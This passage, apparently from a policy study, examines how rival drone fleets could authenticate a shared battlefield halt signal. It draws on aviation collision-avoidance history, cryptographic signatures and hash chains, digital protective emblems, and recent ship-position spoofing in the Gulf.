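In October 2002 the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow an advisory even when a controller orders the opposite. Code7700, a site for professional pilots, reports that ICAO now takes this position, which was already the practice in the United States. The BFU also wanted advisories sent to controllers automatically, because the Zurich controller never knew the Boeing was descending. Aircraft can transmit advisories, but according to *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)*, an aviation safety reference article, ICAO still has no provisions on how controllers should use them.

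The software also had a gap. In 2002 TCAS could already reverse an advisory, which would have directed the Boeing to climb. But to keep advisories from flipping back and forth, it did so only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. These two were descending less than 100 feet apart vertically, so TCAS issued no reversal. Engineers had developed a fix before the accident. In Eurocontrol's simulation, TCAS with the fix issued a reversal that would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had followed it.

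Version 7.1 of TCAS, which the standards body approved in 2008, added logic to recognise this kind of vertical chase. FlightGlobal reports that Europe made it mandatory in 2015, 13 years after the collision. If correcting a shared system takes that long when every owner wants the correction, Blue and Red, who have no common regulator, should expect any fault in their signal to last for years.

### ACAS X in 2026

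TCAS selects its advisories with rules that engineers wrote by hand, while its successor, ACAS X, looks up the best response in a table that a computer worked out in advance. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, which introduced the airliner version, ACAS Xa, into the international standards in 2022, cites an improvement of about 20 per cent, along with fewer unnecessary alerts and reversals. ACAS Xa has to coordinate fully with TCAS version 7.1 because both will be in use for a long time.

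EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) treats both TCAS II and ACAS Xa as meeting the European requirement, and EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, lets operators carry either. It is less clear how many airliners fly with ACAS Xa. The FAA stopped accepting new TCAS II applications in March 2022, but an undated presentation made after that still recorded no certifications of the new equipment. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that the FAA now permits four variants in US airspace.

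ACAS Xu, the version for larger uncrewed aircraft, is at an earlier stage. Unmanned Airspace reports that FAA equipment standards in force since 26 February 2026 include a class of airborne radar intended to support it. Radar can detect aircraft that do not answer queries. Sagetech's *UAS BAA Call 005 Final Report* describes three successful rounds of flight tests of ACAS Xr, a related version for helicopters, under an FAA programme. Each round included planned encounters and a flight near a busy airport.

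When an uncrewed aircraft's autopilot responds directly to advisories, the cockpit disagreement that led to the Tupolev's collision cannot arise, because nobody is on board to overrule an advisory or to notice that it is false.

### False aircraft and false alerts

TCAS does not authenticate its messages. The receiving computer treats a correctly formatted reply as coming from a real aircraft, so a false reply could make a nonexistent aircraft appear on the pilots' display or trigger an instruction to avoid it. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced a security advisory on TCAS II on 21 January 2025 (CISA, 2025).

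Six weeks later, pilots near Washington's Reagan National Airport received a series of false alerts, though apparently no one intended to deceive them. A letter from two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) reports ten false resolution advisories in the first week of March and three go-arounds, in which pilots abandon a landing and circle back. The alerts reached airliners and Coast Guard aircraft, weeks after a collision near the same airport killed 67 people.

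According to the letter, the FAA analysed the radio spectrum and traced the alerts to counter-drone equipment that the Secret Service had switched on at a nearby military site. The FAA had approved the equipment for certain frequencies, with filters to protect neighbouring ones, but found that the Secret Service had operated it outside those limits without giving notice. Senator Ted Cruz similarly blamed tests that the Secret Service and the Navy ran on 1 March despite an FAA warning (Fortune, 2025).

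Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* reports that the Secret Service denied testing on that date, but the House letter covers a whole week and leaves open whether the equipment was on for a test or in response to a real drone. The FAA's measurements are the better evidence, and eleven months later Shepardson (2026), in *US government counter-drone testing disrupted DC flights in 2025*, still attributed the alerts to counter-drone testing.

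Both fleets in the strait would be using counter-drone equipment at full power. At Washington, such equipment produced false collision-avoidance instructions rather than just blocking real ones, so a halt signal needs a format that stray interference cannot imitate. Deliberate forgery is harder to prevent, as false ship-tracking and satellite-navigation signals in conflict zones have shown.

### What would work between enemies

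The most useful lesson for Blue and Red is that they need to share little. Four companies make collision avoidance equipment that differs in detail but uses the same coordination logic. ACAS Xa and TCAS can coordinate even though they choose their manoeuvres by different methods. Blue and Red could keep their software secret and agree only on a short list of messages and the response to each.

Every message on that list must have one obvious meaning. An earlier version of TCAS told pilots to "adjust vertical speed", which always meant to reduce it. Some pilots increased it and moved closer to the other aircraft. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "level off".

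Both sides do the same thing in a halt, so complementary moves matter mainly afterwards, on the separate routes home. Breaking ties by address would not suit enemies, because it would favour the same side every time. If both governments sent a halt at once with different terms, the craft could apply the stricter version of each term, such as the larger area or the later end time, within limits agreed beforehand.

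Überlingen is also a strong argument for deciding in advance whether a person or a machine prevails, and for both sides choosing the same rule. If a halt signal arrives while a Blue officer is ordering an attack, Blue's craft need a rule for which to obey, and Red needs to know that rule. Aviation gives the machine priority. Under FAA guidance reproduced by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that does not respond to an advisory effectively takes responsibility for keeping the aircraft apart.

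That rule saves a great deal of time. If an officer passed on a relayed halt within five seconds of the first shot, about as fast as pilots start to respond to an advisory, the fight would stop at about three craft. With a two-minute check, it would reach all 400. But pilots can act that fast because they do not stop to check, and a false alarm usually does them little harm. An unnecessary climb moves an aircraft a few hundred feet, whereas a false halt during an attack could lead to the loss of a ship.

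Pilots can also trust the other aircraft because both crews want to avoid a collision. Horowitz and Scharre recommend rules that a party harms itself by breaking, and TCAS is an extreme case, since a crew that cheats may die. A navy that ignores a halt may win the battle, so it has a reason to cheat. In TCAS, the first computer to choose a maneuver also limits what the other may do. This is harmless between airliners, but in a battle Red could use its messages to steer Blue's aircraft into a trap.

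Even in civil aviation, people have been reluctant to give outsiders control. The TCAS design lets a ground station use radio to make an aircraft's system less sensitive to threats. This feature was inactive in US airspace when the FAA wrote its booklet, and pilots, controllers and the agency had not agreed to use it.

TCAS also depends on aircraft announcing themselves, which craft in a battle avoid, and it has to track every aircraft nearby. Its designers planned for up to 24 within five nautical miles. At that density, the 240 aircraft in the strait would need about 800 square nautical miles, an area of 20 by 40 nautical miles. A halt could avoid both problems if it were a broadcast that no craft had to answer, but neither side would then know which of the other's craft had received it.

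## Proving that a halt signal is real

If a halt signal had no authentication, like TCAS messages, anyone with a suitable transmitter could make both fleets in the strait stop firing. Each craft therefore has to check who wrote the message, and when, before acting on it. Web browsers routinely make similar checks, but these checks are harder to arrange between Blue and Red, partly because the two sides are enemies and partly because the receivers operate where an enemy can capture and dismantle them.

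### Why a shared secret fails between enemies

Within one navy, a shared secret key is usually enough to prove that a halt signal is real. The sender runs the message and the key through a formula that produces a short tag, and the receiver repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. If the tags match, whoever sent the message had the key.

Anyone who can check a tag can also forge one. Suppose Blue and Red agree on a joint halt that carries a tag from each government. Every craft needs both keys to check both tags. A Blue technician could open one of Blue's boats, copy Red's key and write a halt that Red never approved, and Red's craft would obey it. Afterwards, neither government could prove who had written the message.

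Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, studied the same difficulty in sensors meant to monitor a nuclear test ban. A country that hosts a foreign sensor wants to read the sensor's messages to be sure they contain only measurements. But Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, pointed out that a host who holds the shared key in advance can also forge measurements that the sensor's owner could not tell from real ones.

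The other weakness is capture. If all 400 craft hold the same key, a single boat that drifts ashore is enough to expose it, and the finder can spend months extracting it. ZigBee, a radio standard for smart-home and other connected devices, also relies on one key for the whole network. According to research presented at USENIX (2023), an attacker with that key can send fake messages that appear to come from any device. Blue and Red could give each craft its own key, so that a captured boat endangered only itself, but the sender would then have to broadcast 400 different tags. At 16 bytes each, over a 100-bit-per-second link, that would take more than eight minutes.

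### How a digital signature avoids this

A digital signature uses two keys. The private key makes signatures, and the public key can only check them. Red keeps its private key in its command post and gives the public key to Blue, which loads it into every craft. Someone who captures a craft learns only the public key, which does not need to be secret.

The ElGamal scheme, one of two that Simmons analysed in 1985, shows how this is possible. A toy version uses remainders after division by 23, whereas a real one would use a prime hundreds of digits long. Red picks a secret number, 6, and publishes the remainder of 5^6, which is 8. Anyone could work back from 8 to 6 by trying all the possibilities, but no ordinary computer could do this with a large enough prime.

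Suppose the number 7 means "halt". To sign it, Red takes these steps:

1. Pick a random number, here 3, and calculate the remainder of 5^3, which is 10.
2. Find a number y for which 6 × 10 + 3y leaves a remainder of 7 after division by 22 (one less than the prime). The answer is 19.
3. Broadcast the message 7 with the signature (10, 19).

A Blue craft calculates 5^7 from the message, and 8^10 × 10^19 from the signature and Red's public key. Both leave a remainder of 17 when divided by 23, so the craft accepts the halt. If someone had changed the message to 8, the first calculation would have left 16 and the craft would have rejected the halt. Checking a signature uses only public numbers, but the second step of signing requires the secret number 6.

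A joint halt works as intended with signatures, because Blue can check Red's signature but cannot forge it. The signed message is also evidence, since a neutral state could check it later and Red could not plausibly claim that Blue had made it up.

### A code that works once

A halt signal doesn't have to carry much information, which allows a simpler method based on a hash function. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint of fixed length (32 bytes for SHA-256, a common choice). The calculation is quick, but there is no known practical way to reverse it.

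In peacetime Red picks a random 32-byte code, x, keeps it secret and gives Blue only its hash. Both governments load the hash into their craft, together with the terms of the halt. To order the halt, Red broadcasts x. Each craft hashes what it receives and holds its fire if the result matches the stored value. Like the destruct code that the physicist Sherman Frankel proposed for missiles launched by mistake, x does nothing until someone sends it. Anyone who captures a craft can learn the hash but not x, and with about 10^77 possible codes nobody is going to guess it.

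The drawback is that x can only trigger terms already stored in the craft's memory, whereas a signed message can specify an area and an end time that the governments chose a minute ago. The two sides could, for example, prepare eight codes to cover every combination of two areas and four durations, which would need only 256 bytes of storage in each craft. But they would still have to predict which areas and durations they would want.

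For a joint halt, each craft stores two hashes, one from Blue and one from Red, and stops only when it has received both matching codes. Neither side can work out the other's code, but whichever side releases its code first gives the other an advantage. If Blue goes first, Red can withhold its code until its destroyers are in position and then complete the halt. Blue's code therefore needs to expire quickly.

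A code is also public once someone has used it, so anyone who recorded Monday's halt could send it again on Thursday. Blue and Red could load a new hash after every halt, but craft at sea might not receive it. A hash chain, which the computer scientist Leslie Lamport proposed for passwords in 1981, avoids the reloading. Red hashes a secret number 1,000 times, using each result as the input to the next step. The craft store only result 1,000. For the first halt, Red releases result 999. The craft hash it once, get result 1,000, accept the halt and store 999 in its place. The next halt uses 998. If someone replays 999 on Thursday, its hash no longer matches the stored value, and nobody can work out 998 from 999 without reversing the hash.

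An underwater craft that missed Monday's halt would still accept the recording on Thursday, because it has not updated its memory. Giving each code a time slot fixes this. With one code for every ten minutes, a chain of 52,560 codes lasts a year. The craft reads the slot number from its clock, hashes the code that number of times and checks that the result matches the end of the chain. A chip that calculates a million hashes a second could work through the whole chain in about a twentieth of a second. Releasing the code for slot 500 also reveals the codes for slots 1 to 499, but those have expired. The European navigation system Galileo uses a chain of this kind to authenticate its signals.

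Slots also limit how long Red can hold Blue's half of a joint halt without using it, but ten minutes is far too long in a fight where every craft can be engaged in 80 seconds. Ten-second slots would shorten that delay and need about 3.2 million codes a year, which is manageable. However, both sides' clocks would have to agree to within a second or two, which may not be practical, and both halves would have to arrive within the same ten seconds.

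### What fits through a slow link

Jamming may leave only a very slow connection. At 100 bits a second, the longer the proof, the more of the fight is over before it arrives. The last column below assumes that the broadcast begins 60 seconds after the first shot, when 128 craft are fighting, and that their number keeps doubling every ten seconds.

| What the sender transmits | Bytes | Seconds | Craft fighting when it ends |
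|---|---|---|---|
| One-time code from one side | 32 | 2.6 | 153 |
| One-time codes from both sides | 64 | 5.1 | 183 |
| Digital signature from one side | 64 | 5.1 | 183 |
| Digital signatures from both sides | 128 | 10.2 | 260 |
| Quantum-resistant signature from one side | 2,420 | 194 | 400 |

The signatures also need a message to sign. Twenty bytes for the area and end time would add 1.6 seconds.

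The 2,420-byte signature belongs to a scheme that the US standards agency NIST adopted in 2024. In the short signature schemes now in common use, a large quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public key, and a navy that expects to keep its drones for 20 years has to allow for that. Hash codes are much less vulnerable, since the best known quantum attack on a 32-byte code would still take about 10^38 steps.

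Certificates, the signed documents that browsers use to confirm who owns a public key, also add to the transmission time. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) puts their usual size at one to two kilobytes, which would take 80 to 160 seconds to send at this speed. Blue and Red can avoid the delay by loading each other's public keys before the craft leave port.

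The same method works for the long signatures. In peacetime, the two governments could use quantum-resistant signatures to sign a text stating that whoever reveals the code that produces a certain hash orders a halt on certain terms. The craft would check the signatures in port and store the text. In the fight, the sender would need to send only the 32-byte code, and the signed agreement would still authorize the halt.

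### Exchanging and guarding the keys

All of this depends on Blue loading the public key that Red chose. A spy who replaced that key with their own during delivery could stop Blue's fleet at any time, and Red's halt signals would no longer work.

The Moscow–Washington hotline offers a precedent for exchanging keys between enemies. Operators encrypted messages with tapes of random characters, identical at each end, and used each stretch of tape only once. Under the 1963 agreement, each government prepared the tapes for its own outgoing messages and delivered them to the other's terminal through its embassy there. This shared secret worked because the link had only two ends, so an American officer who used the tapes to forge a message from Moscow could have fooled only colleagues in Washington.

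Public keys and hashes are easier to deliver than key tapes because they are not secret, so nothing is compromised if a courier loses them. Blue only has to check that nobody has replaced them. An officer could do this by reading the hash back over the telephone, since a 32-byte hash is short enough to read aloud as 64 hexadecimal characters.

Private keys and unreleased codes need guarding, and splitting them among several people makes theft harder. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, Red could treat its code as the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and give each of five officers one point on the curve. Any three points determine the parabola and so reveal the code. A parabola through only two of the points could cross the axis at any height, so two corrupt officers would learn nothing about the code. Sending a halt would take longer, because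 three officers would have to respond first. Automatic devices at separate sites could hold the shares and respond faster, but a thief could then get the code by breaking into three devices instead of corrupting three people.

A captured craft gives away only public keys or hashes, so there is nothing to replace. But if an enemy captures a command post and its private key, every craft has to stop trusting that key. Red could keep a master key in a vault and use it to sign an order that cancels the stolen key and names a new one, but that order would have to get through the same jamming as a halt. *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026), a draft of requirements for machine-readable protective signs, requires any authorisation system to allow for stolen keys, for example by cancelling them or by using credentials that soon expire. Patrol drones that return to base every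 day could get a new key every day. An underwater craft on a month-long patrol would need a key that lasted a month, so a thief could use a stolen key for up to a month.

The monitoring network for the nuclear test ban treaty has managed keys like this across borders for years. Draelos's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended public-key methods for the network because the treaty has many parties. Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes the arrangement. A security device at each station generates the keys and signs the data. The equipment sits in a locked vault with a switch that reports intrusions. If a signature fails, the international data centre does not use that data to detect events.

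The treaty organisation also sends signed commands to the station, for example to calibrate an instrument or change a key, and the station must authenticate every remote command. Machines on one state's territory therefore already take signed orders from an international body, which makes the network the closest parallel in operation to a third-party halt. The parallel is limited because calibrating a seismometer does the host country no harm and the station is not under attack.

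Signatures do not protect against an insider with legitimate access. They prove only that someone used Red's key, so a Red officer who wants to lose the war, or to win it by a trick, can produce a valid one. Splitting the key stops a lone officer but not a group acting together. An insider on Blue's side could do as much damage without stealing anything. The technician who loads Red's hash into Blue's craft could instead load one whose secret input they know, and could then halt the fleet at will. To guard against this, two teams that never meet could each check the stored values before a craft sails.

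A digital signature could have shown the captain of U-977 that the surrender orders came from the German command, but not whether the command had sent them freely.

### Genuine messages in the wrong place

In a relay attack, someone immediately forwards a genuine message to receivers it was not meant for. Checking the signature and time slot does not reveal the attack, because the message is real and fresh. Suppose Blue also has craft in another sea, loaded with the same hashes. A listener in the strait could send the released code there by satellite link and rebroadcast it, stopping those craft too. The two sides can prevent this by using different codes for each area, or by naming the area in the signed text and having each craft compare it with its own position. The second method fails if someone has given the craft a false position.

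Red could do more harm by relaying a joint halt selectively. It could rebroadcast the signal at high power near Blue's craft, jam it near its own, and blame the jamming on somebody else. Blue's craft would then halt while Red's continued. A stronger signature would not prevent this, because both governments would really have signed the message.

Relays would also be a problem after the halt if each stopped craft transmitted a signed message confirming that it had stopped, so that nobody fired on it. A boat that was still attacking could pick up a halted boat's message and retransmit it as its own. One defence is to send a query and time the reply, much as TCAS measures distance. If a boat three kilometres away has to fetch its answer from another boat seven kilometres further on, the radio waves travel an extra 14 kilometres and the reply arrives about 47 microseconds late. This works only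 if halted craft reply almost instantly and after a fixed delay.

Designers of digital emblems for hospitals must consider similar tricks, because an attacker might copy an emblem or hide behind a protected computer. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025) presents a design with a working prototype and security proofs that a computer can check. The design is for networked devices, not weapons at sea.

### Simmons and the hidden channel

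The sensors that Simmons worked on at Sandia had to satisfy two parties who each expected the other to cheat. The monitoring country wanted to be sure that the host had not altered the measurements, and the host wanted to be sure that the sensor was not also spying. Simmons proposed authenticating the data without hiding them. In one example, the sensor adds 16 zeros to the end of a 48-bit measurement and encrypts all 64 bits with a private key. The host holds the matching public key, so it can decrypt and read each message before letting it leave the country. If the host invents a message, there is a one in 65,536 chance that it will decrypt to something ending in 16 zeros.

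Simmons's later paper *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* extended this to any number of parties. Each party contributes its own authentication channel, and the system links the channels. Each party has to trust only the part it supplied, and all the parties would have to conspire to make an undetectable forgery. None of the data has to be kept secret from anyone. A joint halt with two signatures follows the same principle.

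But Simmons had also found that a signature can carry a secret message. When Red signed the number 7 in the toy example, it picked the random number 3 and got the signature (10, 19). Picking 5 would have given (20, 17), which passes the same check. An accomplice who knows Red's secret number, 6, can work out from either signature which random number Red used, so Red can let 3 stand for one thing and 5 for another. Everyone else sees a valid signature on the word "halt" and has no practical way to tell whether it hides a message. With numbers of realistic size, the hidden message can be as long as the visible one.

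A signature that proves a message is real can also carry hidden information. Simmons (1998) recalls in *The history of subliminal channels* that in 1978 the United States considered a system to let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviets would have wanted signed reports that the Americans could not forge. But ten bits are enough to number 1,000 silos, so a few bits hidden in each signature could have defeated the scheme by identifying the silo.

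ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) adds, from an earlier account by Simmons, that the Soviets were to build the cryptographic part of the sealed unit at each site. The US National Security Agency accepted the flaw in theory but thought it easy to prevent, and the plan fell through because of its cost. The blog also reports a reader's doubt that the SALT II treaty required the cut in Minuteman missiles that the story depends on, and it does not seem to have done so. Simmons may have confused the Minuteman with the later MX, a historical error that would not affect the mathematics.

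The hidden channel would matter to Blue if its craft had to confirm a halt with a signature from a chip that Red had supplied, because the chip could hide the craft's position in the signature. Twenty bits are enough to identify one of the 600,000 squares, each 100 metres wide, in 6,000 square kilometres of sea. According to Simmons, the most popular signature schemes could conceal a couple of hundred bits by 1998. A one-time code can't carry hidden bits in this way, because Red fixed it long before the fight and there is only one valid reply. The chip could still leak a little by varying how long it took to reply.

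A postscript to Simmons's 1985 paper reports that, in the week after he presented it, the mathematician John Pollard broke one of the two signature schemes it discussed, the one Simmons had considered more attractive and practical. If someone broke the scheme in Blue's and Red's craft, both navies would need a replacement already installed and an agreed way to switch to it.

### Protective emblems that machines can read

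The closest thing to a shared signal now being developed is meant for hospitals. A red cross painted on a hospital's roof can't identify its computers to a cyberattacker, so since 2020 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has worked with research institutions on a digital equivalent. ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* explains that the organization chose a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM) after consulting states and experts for nearly four years.

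An ADEM emblem is a signed statement that certain network addresses are protected under the laws of war. Linker's *ADEM Core Specification* (2026) requires each emblem to state when it was issued, when it takes effect and when it expires. The sample emblem is valid for 31 days. Anyone can sign such a statement, so an authority such as a state signs a separate endorsement that ties the public key of an organisation, such as a hospital, to its name. The endorsement may limit which addresses the hospital can mark and how long each emblem lasts. Organisations must also record their main keys in public logs, so that they cannot later deny that the keys are theirs. Linker strongly advises against accepting an emblem backed only by a signature from a key the reader has no reason to trust.

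Two opposing governments, Blue and Red, could each keep a long-term key in a vault and use it to endorse a new halt key every month, valid for one area only. A thief who stole a halt key could use it for a few weeks at most.

A military hacker also has to be able to check for an emblem without revealing that an attack may be coming, which *ADEM* (2023) calls "covert inspection". Otherwise, as Fainchtein and colleagues observe, the emblem could warn its owner of an attack, and attackers would stop looking for it. A broadcast halt signal meets this requirement easily, because a craft can listen for it without revealing anything, at least until it has to acknowledge the signal. Fainchtein and colleagues also mention that someone might replay an emblem after its owner has removed it, just as someone might replay Monday's halt on Thursday.

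Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* reports that the ICRC presented a prototype of its digital emblem near Geneva on 9 July 2026. The ICRC developed it with the university ETH Zurich. Several national Red Cross societies had tested the prototype, and further testing will take several years. States will then have to write the emblem into law, either by amending an annex to a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions or by negotiating a new protocol, which would take longer. In November 2026 the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, China, chose the project as one of its outstanding cases, according to ICRC's *The Digital Emblem* (2026).

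The technical standards are also at an early stage. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, started on them in July 2025. Its charter, in IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)*, calls for a list of requirements, then an architecture, then a protocol. The group had planned to take final comments on the requirements in November 2025, but the IETF still listed them as a draft in July 2026. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has scheduled a technical report for January 2028, and ITU's *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems* lists Saudi Arabia, Microsoft and Broadcom among the report's supporters. Blue and Red would not need a worldwide standard, which should save them years. But obeying a halt means stopping in the middle of a battle, which demands more of armed forces than respecting an emblem on a hospital that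 the law already forbids them to attack.

Whiteflag is aimed more directly at weapons. It is an open standard for protective signs, emergency signals and similar messages, which it records on a blockchain, a ledger copied across many computers so that no one can alter it unnoticed. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) lists smart weapons among the possible readers of these messages. Whiteflag can use the Bitcoin network, among others, but Bitcoin adds a new block only about every ten minutes, so it could not carry a halt in a flash war. It might serve afterwards as a record of who had ordered what.

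Hinck and colleagues propose an emblem that autonomous weapons could detect across several radio frequencies. A hospital would continuously transmit its position and a secure code by radar. An approaching weapon would look up the position and code in a database, then query a radio tag on the building and break off its attack when the tag replied. A missile might receive the signal up to 30 seconds before impact. Nobody has fielded this system, which would require new receivers on existing weapons and a database link that works despite jamming.

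One proposal would make the ICRC the central authority that certifies emblems and cancels misused ones. D'Cunha and Vignati, who advise the ICRC, reject any such central body, arguing that each state should decide for itself when its medical services display the emblem. The dispute hardly matters for a halt between two navies, because each side can certify its own keys.

Hinck and colleagues are more worried about misuse. People have long abused the red cross to shield military targets, but a signal that makes weapons break off an attack automatically would be far more useful to a cheat. A human check would not remove the temptation, because the attack would pause while someone decides, and the defenders could use that time to shoot the weapon down. In the strait, Red would hold a valid key, so it would not need to forge the signal.

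## What false ship and satellite-navigation signals have done in conflict zones

A craft that has accepted a genuine halt still needs to know its position and the time, because the halt covers only part of the sea for a limited time. Most craft get both from navigation satellites. In several recent conflicts, people have falsified satellite signals, ships' reported positions, or both.

### How ships fix and report their positions

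GPS, Europe's Galileo and other global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) locate a receiver by timing satellite signals. Each satellite broadcasts its orbit and the time it sent the signal. The receiver multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. It needs at least four satellites because it must solve for three coordinates and the error of its own cheap clock. A signal that arrives a microsecond late adds 300 metres to the calculated distance. The same calculation sets the receiver's clock, so a false signal can corrupt both position and time.

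Genuine satellite-navigation signals travel about 20,000 kilometres and are very faint when they arrive. The signal from an unobstructed one-watt transmitter ten kilometres away is more than 10,000 times stronger, and a receiver may lock onto it instead. The format of the original civilian GPS signal is public so that any manufacturer can build a receiver, but this also lets anyone imitate the signal. According to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026), many ships use only this signal, and free tools make it simple to spoof.

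The Automatic Identification System (AIS) broadcasts a ship's identity, position, course and speed by radio, mainly so that other ships can avoid it. Large merchant ships have to use it, but warships may switch it off. Shore stations and satellites also collect the broadcasts and pass them to tracking sites such as MarineTraffic. Like TCAS, AIS does not authenticate its messages. The engineer Todd Humphreys told NPR (2021) that a secure version would require replacing hundreds of thousands of ships' radios.

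A ship can appear in the wrong place because interference has made its receiver calculate the wrong position, its crew is broadcasting a false position, or an outsider has faked messages in its name. In the last case, the ship's own instruments may show nothing wrong.

### The warships that were somewhere else

In February 2021, tracking data showed nine Swedish warships on manoeuvres south of the naval base at Karlskrona. The Swedish navy said they had not been there. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes how the analyst Bjorn Bergman found a technical pattern in the false messages and searched a worldwide archive for it. Between August 2020 and July 2021, the same pattern appeared in parts of the tracks of nearly 100 American and European naval vessels.

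Bergman compared the tracks of 15 of these vessels, from seven countries, with satellite images taken at the same times. None of the images showed a ship at the suspect position, but when the same vessels were sending normal messages, the images showed a ship every time. One radar image did not show a 100-metre American survey ship, although it clearly showed two fishing trawlers of 27 and 35 metres. The images are very good evidence that the suspect positions of these 15 vessels were false, while the only evidence for the others is the pattern.

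The most dangerous false AIS track showed the British destroyer HMS Defender, along with a Dutch frigate, approaching Sevastopol, a Russian naval base in occupied Crimea, in the early hours of 19 June 2021. Euronews (2021) reported that a live webcam showed both ships docked in Odessa, roughly 300 kilometres away. Four days later HMS Defender did sail past Crimea, about 1.8 nautical miles inside waters that Russia claims, and Russian forces said they fired warning shots and dropped bombs in its path. The destroyer was broadcasting AIS at the time. Bergman points out that if it had not been, someone could easily have published a false track that put it closer to the shore or showed it manoeuvring aggressively.

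Many people blamed Russia. The British defence think tank RUSI's *The UK and Russia as Aggressor and Defender* notes that analysts usually associate this kind of spoofing with Russian electronic warfare, but it offers only a guess about the motive. On 29 June the American destroyer USS Ross also appeared off Sevastopol while it was moored in Odessa. *Who "Moved" the Position of a U.S. Navy Ship* (Goward, 2021) notes that no other vessels seem to have been affected, unlike in the wide-area spoofing Russia had long carried out in the region. The false and suspect tracks showed 11 warships of NATO and its allies entering Russian waters or the disputed waters around Crimea, but two showed Russian warships entering Ukrainian and Polish waters. Bergman did not identify a culprit.

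One of the false positions, near Kiel, supposedly came from a shore antenna in Poland more than 300 miles away, though such antennas normally reach about 60 miles. This suggests that somebody fed at least some of the messages into the data networks without broadcasting them near the ships. If so, Blue's craft would not have received them by radio, but Blue's government might have seen them on a tracking site.

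### A collision near the Strait of Hormuz

Just after midnight on 17 June 2025, during the fighting between Iran and Israel, the tanker Front Eagle turned right and hit another tanker, the Adalynn, in the Gulf of Oman. Both caught fire, and the coast guard of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) rescued the Adalynn's 24 crew. Interference with satellite navigation had increased since the fighting began, and the collision soon became an example of its possible effects.

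Windward's *GPS Jamming Falsely Placed VLCC Front Eagle in Iran Prior to Collision* reports sustained interference during the tanker's voyage. Windward sells ship-tracking services, but Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding* also says that interference was active in the area at the time. It adds that GPS interference was blamed for the grounding of the container ship MSC Antonia a month earlier. Lloyd's List dates one disturbance of the Front Eagle's AIS to 15 June, more than 24 hours before the collision.

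The UAE's energy ministry instead made a preliminary finding that one of the ships had probably misjudged its navigation, according to MarineLink's *UAE Cites "Navigational Error" as Crash Cause Near Strait of Hormuz* (2025). The Front Eagle's owner, Frontline, also denied any link with the conflict, though it had a stake in the outcome. Invezz's *Navigational error blamed for two oil tanker crash near Strait of Hormuz* (2025) reports that TankerTrackers, a monitoring service with no obvious stake, put the Front Eagle's speed at 13.1 knots and the Adalynn's at 4.8, and saw no sign that electronic warfare was the cause.

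None of these accounts shows that a false position caused the turn. Two ships that close can see each other's lights and radar echoes, neither of which depends on GPS. The AIS plots of the last minutes could also be wrong, because AIS repeats whatever position the satellite receiver supplies. Investigators would face the same problem if a weapon hit something during a halt, because its operator could blame any nearby interference whether or not it was the cause.

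### The Gulf in 2026

The war between the United States and Iran that began on 28 February 2026 produced far more interference. Lloyd's List's *War zone GNSS interference surges across the Middle East Gulf* counted 1,735 events affecting 655 cargo ships in the first days, each typically lasting three to four hours. Windward, which counts differently, reported more than 1,650 ships affected on 7 March alone. The interference made ships appear to be inland, at airports and at a nuclear power plant. A ship that appears at an airport has usually received a false signal rather than just lost the real one, though many reports call both kinds of interference jamming.

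Ramsey Faragher, who heads the Royal Institute of Navigation, judged from the locations of the new hotspots that the most likely source was neighbouring states trying to confuse Iranian drones, although he thought Iranian vessels might also have been transmitting. A government trying to confuse drones can thus falsify the positions of hundreds of ships without meaning to deceive them, and Blue and Red would have the same reason to do so in the strait.

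On 10 March the false positions formed straight lines, as though ships off the UAE were sailing towards Hormuz. Schuler's *Electronic Fog of War* (2026) reports that MarineTraffic identified these tracks as false by comparing them with the ships' reported headings. A ship's heading normally comes from a compass, so spoofing GPS does not change it. In other cases, the reported speed revealed the false signal. DefenseMirror's *Ship Clusters Appear near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) describes vessels that appeared to travel at more than 100 knots. UKMTO, the British naval office that takes reports from merchant ships, was already flagging any large merchant vessel that appeared to exceed 25 knots, according to its *Summary Report* (2025).

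Interference continued after the two countries agreed a ceasefire on 8 April. On 3 May JMIC (2026), a naval information centre for merchant shipping, reported that it was sporadic and less than in March. The ceasefire ended on 8 July. In the week to 28 August, UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) recorded 26,358 anomalous AIS positions across a region that includes the Red Sea, yet crews had submitted only 24 reports of interference in the previous 30 days. Harding's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026) reported that by November jamming was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day near Hormuz and companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation.

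On 22 November, a false track of an Iranian supertanker called Khat Shekan, or "Line Breaker", appeared on ship-tracking sites, and by the next day the ship seemed to have passed the US naval forces blockading Iran. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) reports that analysts doubted the track because the ship had no permanent identification number, no earlier voyages and no entry in several other databases. FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026) reports that the ship's call sign belonged to a chemical tanker then in Spain, and that satellite images showed no vessel making the voyage. Some analysts thought Tehran was sending a message, but nobody has traced the signal.

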